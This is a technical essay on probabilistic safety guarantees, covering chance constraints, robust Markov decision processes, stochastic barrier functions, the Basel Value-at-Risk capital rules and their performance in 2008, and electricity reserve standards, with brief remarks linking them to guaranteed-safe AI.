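A grid or an automatic controller runs for years, so a small risk at each step adds up. If each step has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failure and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Over 10,000 steps, it is 63%.

### When risks multiply and when they only add

If the risk of failure at each step is at most ε whatever has happened so far, the chance of n safe steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The steps need not be independent, as long as this limit holds in every situation the system can reach without failing.

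A chance constraint usually gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average probability of failure across conditions. A reserve that falls short in 5% of hours overall may fall short in 1% of calm hours and 30% of stormy ones. A limit of ε on this average at each step supports only the union bound, which caps the probability of any failure over n steps at nε.

For 1,000 steps with a risk of 10⁻⁴ each, the union bound gives 10% and the formula for independent steps gives 9.5%, so the difference hardly matters, but it matters more when nε is large. With a 5% hourly risk over 20 hours, the union bound gives a 100% chance of a shortfall, while the formula for independent steps gives 64%. The chance would be 100% if the grid ran short in exactly one hour out of every 20. It could be as low as 5% if shortfalls occurred either in all 20 hours or in none.

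Suppose the operator accepts a 5% risk of any shortfall over a whole day or year. The table divides that risk equally among the hours and gives the reserve for each. The last column gives the number of independent hourly scenarios that the scenario approach needs for a single reserve at β = 10⁻⁶.

| Period with a 5% risk | Risk per hour | Reserve, normal distribution | Reserve, only mean and standard deviation known | Scenarios |
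|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 5% | 164.5 MW | 436 MW | 270 |
| Day | 0.21% | 287 MW | 2,189 MW | 6,625 |
| Year | 0.0006% | 439 MW | about 41,900 MW | 2.4 million |

If the distribution is normal, proving that the hours are independent would save the operator only about 1 MW for the daily limit. Knowing the tail matters far more. Without a distribution to rely on, she would need 276 years of hourly data for the yearly limit.

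The confidence parameter β accumulates only when the operator recalculates the reserve from new data. If she sets the reserve once, β counts once, however long she keeps it. If she recalculates it every hour, each calculation has its own chance of using misleading data, and the union bound adds these chances up.

### Planning with uncertain transition probabilities

Adding up hourly risks ignores what the operator can do between one hour and the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) models these actions. It consists of states, actions and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

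The best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) point out that estimates of them are often far from accurate. They and, separately, Iyengar developed a robust version in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions, so in effect every step has its own ambiguity set. A world model in guaranteed-safe AI that returns a set of distributions could take this form.

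Suppose the grid is either calm or strained, and a blackout ends the process. A calm grid becomes strained in the next hour with a probability between 3% and 10%, with a best estimate of 5%. When the grid is strained, the operator chooses between two repairs:

- A quick repair causes a blackout with a probability between 1% and 3% (best estimate 1.5%), and otherwise makes the grid calm.
- A slow repair causes a blackout with a probability of exactly 2%, and otherwise leaves the grid strained 60% of the time.

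Let v_t(s) be the worst-case probability of a blackout when the grid is in state s with t hours left. It is 0 when no time is left and 1 after a blackout. Robust dynamic programming works backwards from the end:

v_{t+1}(s) = min over actions a of { max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) v_t(s′) }.

| Hours left | Calm | Strained, quick repair | Strained, slow repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3% | **2%** |
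| 2 | 0.2% | **3%** | 3.18% |
| 3 | 0.48% | **3.19%** | 3.84% |

The slow repair is safer with one hour left, but the quick repair is safer with two or more, because a grid that stays strained faces another risk of a blackout. Over 24 hours from a calm start, this policy has a worst-case blackout probability of 6.0%. An operator who always chose the repair with the smaller worst-case risk in the current hour would face 8.3%. With the best estimates in place of the sets, the figure would be 1.6%.

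If the sets are estimated from data, the bound holds whenever they contain the true transition probabilities, as with a Wasserstein ball. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, leaves the proof as an exercise. The operator has a separate set for each state and action, so she has to divide β among them.

### Rectangularity

The calculation was easy because the worst distribution for each state and action could be chosen independently of the others. This property is called rectangularity because the full set of models is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Grand-Clément explains that, for a fixed policy, an imaginary adversary who chooses the worst distribution in each state is solving an ordinary MDP. The standard algorithms therefore still work, including those for problems with no fixed end.

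Rectangularity can also make the bound much too pessimistic. Suppose that in hot weather the grid becomes strained in 10% of calm hours and quick repairs cause a blackout 1% of the time, while in cold weather both figures are 3%. If one kind of weather lasts all day, the operator's policy has at most a 2.2% chance of a blackout. The rectangular set gives a bound of 6.0% because it also allows the strain rate of hot weather to combine with the repair risk of cold weather. The bound is still valid, since the rectangular set contains both real possibilities.

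Without rectangularity, just evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, in which a traveller moves between cities along given roads and earns a reward only in the home city. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities to keep her away as long as possible, but the probabilities of entering each city must add up to 1, which links the choices in different cities. The worst case is then a tour that visits every city once before returning home, if such a tour exists. Computing the worst-case reward therefore shows whether there is a tour, and deciding that is NP-hard.

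The best policy may also depend on what happened earlier. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner doesn't know which is which. A policy that ignores the past can do no better than toss a coin every time, while one that uses the first result can choose correctly from then on. In the weather example, an operator could likewise learn during the day which kind of weather she faces.

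Researchers have looked for sets between these extremes. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but the choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. The best policy may then randomize. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%, because the uncertain parameter affects the two actions in opposite ways. Another version, r-rectangularity, describes all transitions through a limited number of shared factors. However, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that only s-rectangular models are tractable in full generality, while many others are tractable in a weaker sense. For a safety bound, it seems reasonable to start with a rectangular set and model the links between states only if the bound is too high to be useful.

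### Chance constraints in predictive control

Many controllers cannot list every state in advance, so they plan during operation. In predictive control, the controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. A chance constraint can require that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system stays within limits throughout the planned sequence.

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* builds the scenarios from the controller's past prediction errors. The controller adds randomly drawn sequences of these errors to the predicted path and requires every resulting path to stay within the limits. Successive errors can be correlated, so for a system of two water tanks the controller stores only every third error.

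For ε = 10% and β = 10⁻⁶, the theory requires 19,497 scenarios for a simulated Boeing 747 and 3,797 for the water tanks. The experiments used 50 and 20, respectively. When the aircraft operated near its limits, a standard controller violated them 82 times in 200 steps, while the scenario controller never did. For the water tanks, violations fell from 397 to 40. The aircraft followed its target less closely under the scenario controller, with the typical error in speed rising from 0.74 to 1.08 feet per second.

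The theorem does not explain these good results. The aircraft problem has 961 free variables, so the scenario bound gives no guarantee with only 50 scenarios. Even with 19,497 scenarios, the guarantee would cover fresh draws from the 400 stored errors rather than the errors of a future flight. It would also apply to only one plan at a time. A 10% limit on each plan allows an average of up to 20 violations in 200 steps and gives no useful limit on the chance of at least one violation.

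When no plan satisfies every scenario, the controller falls back on widening the limits by as little as possible, and the guarantee then applies to the widened limits. This keeps the controller running but weakens the original guarantee when the system is in difficulty. A variant that updates its stored errors during operation reduced violations from 97 to 11 under changing noise. The theorem requires errors from an unchanging distribution, so it does not cover this variant.

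### Stochastic barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function bounds the risk over the whole period without tracking every possible path. It assigns each state x a non-negative number B(x), which works like a danger score, and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ b in every starting state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c.

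The probability of staying safe for K steps is then at least 1 − (b + cK), by a 1967 result of Kushner's. The system can become unsafe only if its score reaches 1. The score starts at b or less and rises by at most c per step on average, so its expected value limits the probability of reaching 1 within K steps to b + cK. The third condition applies in every safe state, so the bound doesn't require the states at different times to be independent.

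The third condition bounds an average over the noise, whose distribution the designer may not know. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design*, replace it with a chance constraint. This constraint requires the next score to be at most B(x) + c − ν with probability at least 1 − ε, where ν is a safety margin. In the remaining cases, the score can be as high as its upper bound, M. If ν is at least Mε/(1 − ε), the margin offsets these cases and the average condition holds.

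The designer can then draw noise samples, impose the stricter inequality for each one, and use the scenario theorem to obtain confidence 1 − β. If the barrier is made of flat pieces, one for each region of the state space, the whole problem is a linear program. The earlier method used for comparison needs a number of samples proportional to 1/β instead of ln(1/β).

*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to nonlinear systems. The table gives some of its results at β = 10⁻⁹.

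| Simulated system | Regions | Certified probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional linear system | 27 | 50.8% |
| Drone | 37 | 99.5% |
| Vehicle in a crosswind | 18 | 60.7% |
| Vehicle in a crosswind | 150 | 99.5% |
| Pendulum, two-layer neural-network model | 120 | 34.4% |
| Pendulum, two-layer neural-network model | 480 | 99.5% |
| Car that steers at random | 1,000 | 99.9% |

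More regions give a more flexible barrier and a better certificate, but they also add variables, which require more samples and computing time. The earlier method certified 90.3% for the pendulum at β = 10⁻³ and ran out of memory at 10⁻⁴. The new method did worse on a simple random walk in the 2023 paper, where it certified 76.9% and the earlier method certified 91.0%, though at a weaker β of 10⁻⁶.

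The 50.8% result shows how conservative a barrier can be, since the true probability of staying safe is practically 100%. The system starts within 0.5 of the origin, drifts by at most 0.05 per step with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and has to stay within 2.5 for ten steps. Drift alone can take it only to 1.0, so noise would have to add another 1.5, which is about 47 standard deviations of the total noise over ten steps.

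Part of the gap arises because the barrier doesn't depend on time. A system that drifted steadily outwards would become unsafe after about 40 steps, so the score has to rise to 1 over that period. Ten steps then account for a quarter of the rise, so no barrier of this kind could certify much more than a 75% probability of staying safe.

The highest figures in the table also warrant some caution. The score cannot fall any further where it is at its lowest, so c must be at least as large as the safety margin ν. The 2024 paper states that its experiments use ε = 0.005. Over ten steps, that margin alone subtracts at least 5 percentage points, so no certificate could exceed about 95%. The 99.5% for the drone and the vehicle would require an ε of about 0.0005, and the 99.9% for the car would require about 0.0001. Either the experiments used smaller values of ε than the paper states, or these figures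 exceed what the theorem proves.

The certificates also depend on the model. Mathiesen and colleagues assume that the designer knows the system's dynamics apart from the noise, that the noise is i.i.d. and additive, and that sensors measure the full state. In the pendulum example, the certificate applies to a neural network model of the pendulum, and it would hold for a real pendulum only if the network were accurate enough.

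Longer periods also require more data. Each step adds at least ε to the bound on the failure probability, so certifying a failure probability of 1% over 1,000 steps means setting ε to about 10⁻⁵. For a barrier with as many pieces as the drone's, which has 113 variables, the simple scenario formula gives a requirement of about 27 million noise samples.

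## Value-at-Risk, the Basel capital rules and their record in 2008

In the early 1990s large banks began measuring the risk of their trading positions with Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss they should exceed with probability at most ε over a stated period. Within a few years supervisors allowed them to use VaR to calculate the capital they had to hold. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed how VaR performed when markets changed.

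### A loss limit as a chance constraint

Suppose a bank holds positions x, and market movements ξ cause it a loss of L(x, ξ). A limit of v dollars on the bank's 99% VaR requires

P(L(x, ξ) ≤ v) ≥ 0.99.

Requiring the loss L(x, ξ) to stay at or below v with probability at least 99% is a chance constraint with g(x, ξ) = L(x, ξ) − v and a risk level ε of 1%. A trading desk with a VaR limit takes v as given and adjusts its positions x. Under a capital rule, the bank chooses its positions and holds capital in proportion to their VaR, much as the grid operator buys reserve to cover an imbalance. Bankers call the 99% a "confidence level", but it corresponds to 1 − ε. Published VaR figures usually don't include β, so readers cannot tell how likely it is that unrepresentative data led the bank to misestimate its losses.

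VaR can also rise when a bank diversifies. A $100 bond that becomes worthless with probability 0.8% and otherwise loses nothing has a 99% VaR of zero, because a loss occurs less than 1% of the time. If a bank holds two such bonds and they default independently, the probability that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%, so the VaR of the pair is $100. VaR is therefore not subadditive, since under a subadditive measure the risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. A bank with $200 to invest could reduce its VaR to zero by putting it all into one of the bonds, but it would then lose $200 instead of $100 if that bond defaulted.

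Expected shortfall, the regulators' name for CVaR, avoids this problem. Each bond loses $80 on average in its worst 1% of cases, and the pair loses $100.64 on average in its own worst 1%, well below the $160 sum. VaR is also subadditive if losses are jointly normal, so the defect matters most for positions that rarely lose money but lose a lot when they do.

### Three ways to estimate the quantile

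Historical simulation applies each day's market movements from a past window to the bank's current positions. With a window of 750 days, or about three years, the 99% VaR is roughly the eighth-largest resulting loss. This is the scenario approach with discarding, but without its safety margin. Even if the days were i.i.d., there would be about a 50% chance that the eighth-largest loss had a true violation probability above 1%. To limit that chance to β = 1%, a bank would have to use the second-largest loss.

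The variance–covariance method assumes that market movements are jointly normal and that the value of the positions changes in proportion to them. If the average movement is zero, the VaR is 2.33 √(xᵀΣx), which contains the same square root as the cone constraint for normal uncertainty. The calculation is quick, but it understates fat tails and handles options badly. Monte Carlo simulation instead draws thousands of movements from a fitted distribution and revalues every position under each one. This works for options, but the result still depends on the choice of distribution.

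A large bank's portfolio can contain tens of thousands of positions and depend on several thousand market prices and rates. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, consider it virtually impossible to calculate the joint distribution of all material risks every day, so banks approximate. Of the five large US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, three used standard historical simulation, a fourth scaled the historical data to give more weight to recent volatility, and the fifth simulated from a fitted distribution. The data windows ran from one to five years and averaged about three.

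### The 1996 capital rule

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors to agree on common standards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) offered banks a choice between a standardised method and their own models. A bank that used its own model had to hold capital of at least

max{ yesterday's VaR, (3 + k) × average VaR over the last 60 trading days },

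where VaR is the ten-day 99% figure and k is a penalty between 0 and 1 for poor past performance. Banks could multiply a one-day VaR by √10 to get the ten-day figure, which is correct for normal losses if daily movements are independent and volatility stays constant. With normal losses and no penalty, the rule then requires about 22 times the standard deviation of a day's profit and loss.

The supervisor Gerhard Stahl pointed out in *Three Cheers* (1997) that the factor of 3 can be interpreted in terms of distributionally robust optimization. In the reserve example at a 1% risk level, covering every symmetric distribution with a given standard deviation takes 3.04 times as much reserve as covering the normal distribution alone. Multiplying a VaR based on the normal distribution by 3 therefore makes it hold for nearly any symmetric distribution of losses. If the distribution may be asymmetric,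 the ratio is 4.3. In both cases the bank must know the standard deviation.

### What 250 days can show

A bank that calculates its own capital requirement has an incentive to report a low VaR, so the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision added a check. Its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) compares each day's 99% one-day VaR with the next day's profit or loss. A loss larger than the VaR is an exception, and a correct model should average 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

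A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where supervisors normally raise the multiplier by 0.40 to 0.85 unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, and the multiplier rises to 4.

If exceptions are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. The probability that a correct model leaves the green zone is

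1 − Σ C(250, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, 4,

or 10.8%. A model whose VaR covers only 97% of daily outcomes stays in the green zone with probability 12.8%. The table gives the chances for several levels of true coverage, using the Committee's binomial probabilities.

| True coverage | Green (0 to 4) | Yellow (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
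| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions has a 44% chance of passing without a penalty. The Committee acknowledged that no threshold could reliably separate good models from bad ones, so it chose three zones. Higher coverage also costs money, because for normal losses a 99% VaR is nearly 25% higher than a 97% VaR.

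The green zone is a weaker standard than the guarantees in the scenario approach, because the supervisor presumes that the bank's model is correct until the data contradict it, while the scenario approach requires the planner to show that the violation probability is below ε. A bank with four exceptions in 250 days can claim with 95% confidence only that its violation probability is below about 3.6%. Even with no exceptions, it could only claim a bound of 1.2%.

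The test has other limits that more data would not remove. It uses one-day losses because trading positions change too much within ten days for a meaningful comparison, so it does not check the ten-day figure that determines capital. It also counts exceptions without regard to their size, although the Committee told supervisors to consider size when deciding on a penalty. Finally, the test assumes that exceptions are independent, but the Committee expected that a single sudden change in markets could cause many of them. It said supervisors might then simply require the bank to update its model quickly.

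### Credit risk at 99.9%

For loans, the original accord of 1988 had set capital at fixed percentages for broad classes of borrower. The Basel II accord of 2004 let banks use a formula instead, which sets capital to cover losses over one year with probability 99.9%. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, PD, and under the more advanced version also the share of the loan it would lose in a default, LGD. The capital required per dollar lent is

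K = LGD × [ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ],

with a further adjustment for loans of longer maturity. Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and R is a correlation.

The formula comes from a model in which each borrower's finances depend on one common factor, such as the state of the economy, and on the borrower's own luck. The borrower defaults if the combination falls below a threshold. The bank has so many small loans that individual luck averages out, and only the common factor can cause a large loss. The Φ(·) term gives the default rate when the common factor takes its worst value in a thousand years. The formula subtracts PD because banks cover the average loss separately.

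For a corporate loan with a 1% probability of default and an LGD of 45%, the rules set the correlation R at about 19%. In the thousand-year recession, 14% of such borrowers default, so the bank needs capital of 5.9 cents per dollar lent, before the maturity adjustment. If the true correlation were 35%, the default rate would be 27% and the bank would need 11.6 cents. The required capital depends heavily on a number that supervisors chose and that the bank's own default history can hardly confirm.

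The single factor also makes the capital for one loan independent of the rest of the portfolio. The rule is therefore easy to apply, but a bank with all its loans in one industry must hold the same capital as a bank with similar loans spread across the economy. Nobody can backtest the result, because at one observation a year, showing a violation probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence would take 2,995 years without a violation. The crisis was not a clean test of the formula either, because many banks had only just adopted Basel II or had not yet done so. The evidence from 2008 mainly concerns VaR for trading positions.

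### The record before and during the crisis

Before the crisis, banks' VaR figures were mostly too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien obtained daily profits and VaR estimates for six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. On average, losses exceeded VaR on less than 0.5% of days, compared with the intended 1%. At four of the banks, average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the actual 99th-percentile loss. But when losses did exceed VaR, the excess could be large, and at one bank it averaged more than three times the average VaR. Nearly all of these losses came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt.

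The VaR figures were high partly because the reported profits included fees, which VaR models leave out. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that cautious banks also overstate their VaR because supervisors penalise them for too many exceptions but not for too few. He called the models "very inaccurate!" and listed the conservatism and the clustering as separate faults.

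O'Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern on a larger scale. At the five banks they studied, exceptions were close to zero before June 2007 and far too frequent afterwards. The Swiss bank UBS reported 25 exceptions in the last quarter of 2008, ten times the number expected in a whole year (UBS, 2009).

| Bank and period | Share of days with an exception |
|---|---|
| Intended rate | 1% |
| Six large US banks, 1998 to early 2000 | under 0.5% on average |
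| Three of five US banks, from June 2007 | 2.7% to 4% |
| The other two US banks, from June 2007 | 5% and 10% |
| UBS, last quarter of 2008 | nearly 40% |
| UBS, first quarter of 2009 | about 3% |

The US banks held too much capital against trading losses in calm years and too little when markets were in turmoil, which a limit on the average frequency of exceptions cannot rule out. From the early 2000s through the crisis, four of the five banks had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so a supervisor who looked only at the long-run average would have concluded that the chance constraint held.

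The penalties were also too small for the worst models. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 4 adds a third to required capital. If losses are normally distributed, that restores the 99% standard for a model with exceptions on 4% of days, but a model with exceptions on 10% of days would need a multiplier of about 5.4. The rule does not automatically raise the multiplier any further beyond ten exceptions.

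### Short samples from calm years

In June 2007 a typical three-year window contained little except calm markets. If volatility suddenly doubles for a bank with normally distributed losses and a 750-day historical simulation that it updates daily, the probability of an exception rises from 1% to 12%. The VaR increases as turbulent days enter the window, but the probability is still 8.5% after three months and 3% after a year. The bank should expect about 16 exceptions in the first year, which puts it well into the red zone.

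Real banks were slower, because they updated their market data with an average lag of about a month. O'Brien and Szerszen found that VaR varied mostly over periods longer than a quarter, while profits and losses varied mainly from day to day and week to week. At the two worst-performing banks, VaR stayed in a narrow range despite large and continuing losses. UBS's exceptions fell from 25 to two, which the bank attributed partly to a better model and partly to adding the volatile weeks of late 2008 to its historical data.

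A more responsive model would have helped. O'Brien and Szerszen also estimated VaR with GARCH models, which forecast tomorrow's volatility from recent gains and losses. The exception rate for these models was close to the 1% target before the crisis. During the crisis they still had too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks' own models, and the exceptions did not cluster. The GARCH models also overreacted to single large losses. Because they use only total profits, they cannot show which positions are risky.

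### Positions the models left out

The largest losses at UBS came from a different source, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). These pool other securities, here mostly backed by US mortgages, and pay investors in a fixed order. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of that came from CDOs. UBS kept the "super senior" portions, which were paid first and had the top rating, AAA, and it held $50 billion of them just before the crisis.

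The bank's systems classified these holdings as almost free of risk because of their rating and the protection the bank had bought against losses. The bank considered them "VaR neutral", so they disappeared from important risk reports. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, yet senior managers saw only the net figures. The low VaR also meant the positions required little capital. The models did not account for how quickly the lower layers of a CDO can vanish when mortgages default together, which leaves the top layer exposed.

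A larger ambiguity set for market prices would not have fixed this. Distributionally robust methods allow for errors in the distribution P, but the mistake was in the loss function g(x, ξ). If the function assigns no loss to a position, the position's calculated VaR is zero under every distribution in the set.

Liquidity caused another error of this kind. A ten-day VaR covers the loss only if the bank can sell or hedge within ten days. UBS's traders believed they could sell the $50 billion of super senior CDOs at short notice, and a separate unit kept part of the bank's emergency cash reserve in AAA-rated securities that it expected to sell within a month. When buyers disappeared, UBS wrote down that reserve by $1.99 billion. Stress tests, which UBS describes as an essential complement to VaR, didn't reveal the danger because they relied on historical data and the bank had rejected harsher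 scenarios as unrealistic.

### One rule for every bank

Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that VaR rules could destabilise an economy and induce crashes that would otherwise not happen. They argued that risk is endogenous, meaning that it depends partly on how banks respond to it.

Suppose ten banks hold the same asset and each is at its VaR limit. If volatility doubles, so does the VaR, and every bank has to sell half its holding. The sales push the price down and increase volatility again, which forces further sales. One bank would hardly affect the price, but ten banks under the same rule might. A model that responds quickly to volatility would produce fewer exceptions but make the sales more abrupt, so better forecasts could worsen the feedback.

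The banks' data give limited support to the strongest version of this argument. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the VaRs of their five banks moved closely together in the crisis, but only because all of them rose slowly, over months. They doubt that such slow adjustment could cause the strong feedback the theory predicts. Berkowitz and O'Brien found no common movement in banks' VaRs, even during the Russian crisis of 1998.

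The evidence is better for a slower form of the problem. O'Brien and Szerszen cite Adrian and Shin, who find that banks' VaR lags market volatility and argue that this makes lending and risk-taking rise and fall with the economic cycle. In calm years, low VaR figures allow banks to grow. UBS had no firm limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007 because its managers trusted their other risk controls.

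### Incentives and JPMorgan's new model

When capital is scarce, managers may want to manipulate the model that determines how much they need. *Market Risks, Internal Models, and Optimal Regulation* works out when penalties for exceptions make honest reporting worthwhile. Models can also fail without being manipulated. In its investigation of UBS, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely for larger bonuses, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. Low capital charges and cheap internal funding rewarded the people who built up the positions, but those people also believed in the bank's controls.

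JPMorgan offers a clearer example of pressure on a model. In January 2012 a unit that invested the bank's spare deposits had built up such large positions in credit derivatives that the whole bank exceeded its VaR limit for several days. The unit introduced a new VaR model at the end of the month, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders then increased their positions. In May the bank abandoned the new model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The positions eventually lost about $6.2 billion, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

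JPMorgan's internal task force reported in 2013 that the unit had considered the old model too conservative. The new one ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates but divided it by their sum, which probably halved the measured volatility. The bank's reviewers had approved the model despite knowing about some of its operational weaknesses.

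The error may have been honest, but the circumstances made it harder to catch. A desk above its limit has much more reason to check a high VaR for mistakes than a low one. The official backtest could not have caught the error quickly, because it takes months of exceptions to identify a bad model, and the positions grew large within weeks.

### What VaR was meant to do

Defenders of VaR reply that it was never meant to measure extreme losses or show whether a bank could survive a crisis. A bank should expect to lose more than its 99% one-day VaR on two or three days a year, and VaR does not measure how much more. On this view, managers who took VaR for a worst case misread it, and banks were supposed to prepare for extreme losses with stress tests and capital.

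This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single exception as proof of failure. It also explains why the exceptions in the table did not by themselves make banks insolvent, since required capital was many times larger than a one-day VaR. But VaR was meant to predict a loss that would be exceeded on only 1% of days, and the reply doesn't explain why losses at the US banks exceeded it on up to 10% of days.

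The reply also omits how regulators used VaR. They multiplied it by three and used the result as the basis for the capital that had to absorb extreme losses. The multiplier could make up for fat tails or a moderate error in volatility, but when VaR was close to zero, as it was for super senior CDOs, tripling it still produced almost no capital.

Danielsson and colleagues had raised several of these problems in 2001. Besides warning about self-reinforcing crashes, they argued that the models underestimated how often different assets lose value together, that better risk measures than VaR existed, and that relying on credit rating agencies was misguided. UBS's losses fit the points about joint losses and ratings very closely. The evidence for a self-reinforcing crash is weaker, so the paper seems most convincing as a criticism of what the models left out.

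### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

In July 2009 the Basel Committee made its first repair by requiring banks to calculate a second, stressed VaR for their current positions, using data from a continuous 12-month period of severe losses, such as 2008. Banks had to hold capital of at least three times the stressed VaR's 60-day average in addition to the original charge. If volatility in the stress period is twice the current level, total capital is three times the original charge. The rule also makes capital less sensitive to current conditions. If current volatility then doubles to the stressed level, required capital rises by a third instead of doubling.

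Stressed VaR corrects for calm samples only to the extent that the next crisis resembles a past one. Like ordinary VaR, it also does not measure the size of losses beyond the quantile. The Committee therefore replaced both VaR figures with expected shortfall at 97.5%, again calibrated to a period of stress, in rules that it published in 2016 and revised in 2019.

Switching from VaR to expected shortfall makes almost no difference when losses are normally distributed. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, is then 2.34 standard deviations, and the 99% VaR is 2.33. For a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 11% higher than VaR. The new rules also replace the uniform ten-day horizon with liquidity horizons of 10 to 120 days, depending on how long a bank would need to sell or hedge each type of risk. They require extra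 capital for risks with too few observed prices to model, and separate tests for each trading desk, so that profits at one desk can no longer mask a bad model at another.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the largest losses. With one year of stress data, the 97.5% figure is the average of about the six largest daily losses. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall from the banks' past profits and found that their estimates were reasonably accurate before the crisis but understated the average loss beyond VaR during it. Testing expected shortfall is also harder than counting exceptions, so the Committee kept VaR for backtesting. The three zones remain, with a base multiplier of 1.5 that rises to 2 in the red zone.

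As of October 2026, VaR and stressed VaR still determine capital for banks that use their own market-risk models in the EU, the UK and the US. The European Commission has postponed the new market-risk rules twice, most recently to 1 January 2027. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority plans to introduce most of its new rules on the same date and those for internal models a year later. US regulators proposed a version based on expected shortfall in July 2023, but banks objected strongly and the regulators did not finalise it. Canada, Japan and Switzerland have already adopted the new rules.

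## Electricity reserves: probabilistic guarantees in use and the case for safeguarded AI

European grid operators work under a 99% rule much like the one for banks' trading losses. Article 157 of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's guideline on operating transmission systems, requires enough reserve to cover power shortages at least 99% of the time and sets a separate 99% requirement for surpluses. If imbalances are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW, the operator needs 232.6 MW of reserve in each direction.

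### Reserve from a year of records

Operators apply the rule to a record of past imbalances. For example, LFC block SHB (2019), which groups the operators of Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, proposed using 15-minute averages from 1 July to 30 June. A year contains 35,040 of these, so the reserve may fall short in at most 350. This is the same calculation as a bank's historical simulation, and like published VaR figures, it does not include a β.

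Neighbouring values resemble each other, so the 35,040 values are not independent. If they were, the operator could be 99% confident that the true violation probability is at most 1.13%, and the missing β would hardly matter. If the record contains only as much information as 365 independent observations, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3%.

Article 157 also requires enough reserve to cover the largest loss of power that a single failure could cause. If the largest power station in the example supplies 400 MW, the operator must hold 400 MW, even though the 99% rule alone requires 232.6 MW. This seems sensible, because engineers know the size of a power station much better than the probability that it will fail. ACER's *Decision 08 2026 RCC Sizing Methodology Annex II* (2026) sets out a method for sizing reserves across whole regions, but leaves the Article 157 calculation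 to the operators.

### Britain's three-hour standard

Britain uses a different kind of standard to decide whether it has enough power stations. The government buys capacity up to four years ahead, aiming for a loss of load expectation of three hours a year, or 0.034% of the time. CMS's *Capacity Market reset* defines loss of load expectation as the average number of hours per year in which demand could exceed supply. Because it is an average, 30 hours of shortage once every ten years would meet the standard, as would three hours every year. Like a chance constraint, the standard does not account for the size of each shortage.

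But the standard does imply a price for shortages. CMS reports an official estimate that new capacity costs £49 per kilowatt a year after subtracting its other revenues. A kilowatt needed for three hours a year is therefore worth buying only if customers value the electricity at about £16 per kilowatt-hour or more.

Officials have bought more capacity than the standard requires. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the government, finds that both the system operator and the minister have preferred a lower loss of load expectation than the standard since 2014. A year earlier, the Panel of Technical Experts (2025) saw a continuing need for the government to review the standard and consider aligning it with this more cautious practice. The government has kept the standard at three hours for the auctions covering 2027/28 and 2030/31. The published standard therefore overstates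 the risk that officials accept.

### Power flow with uncertain wind

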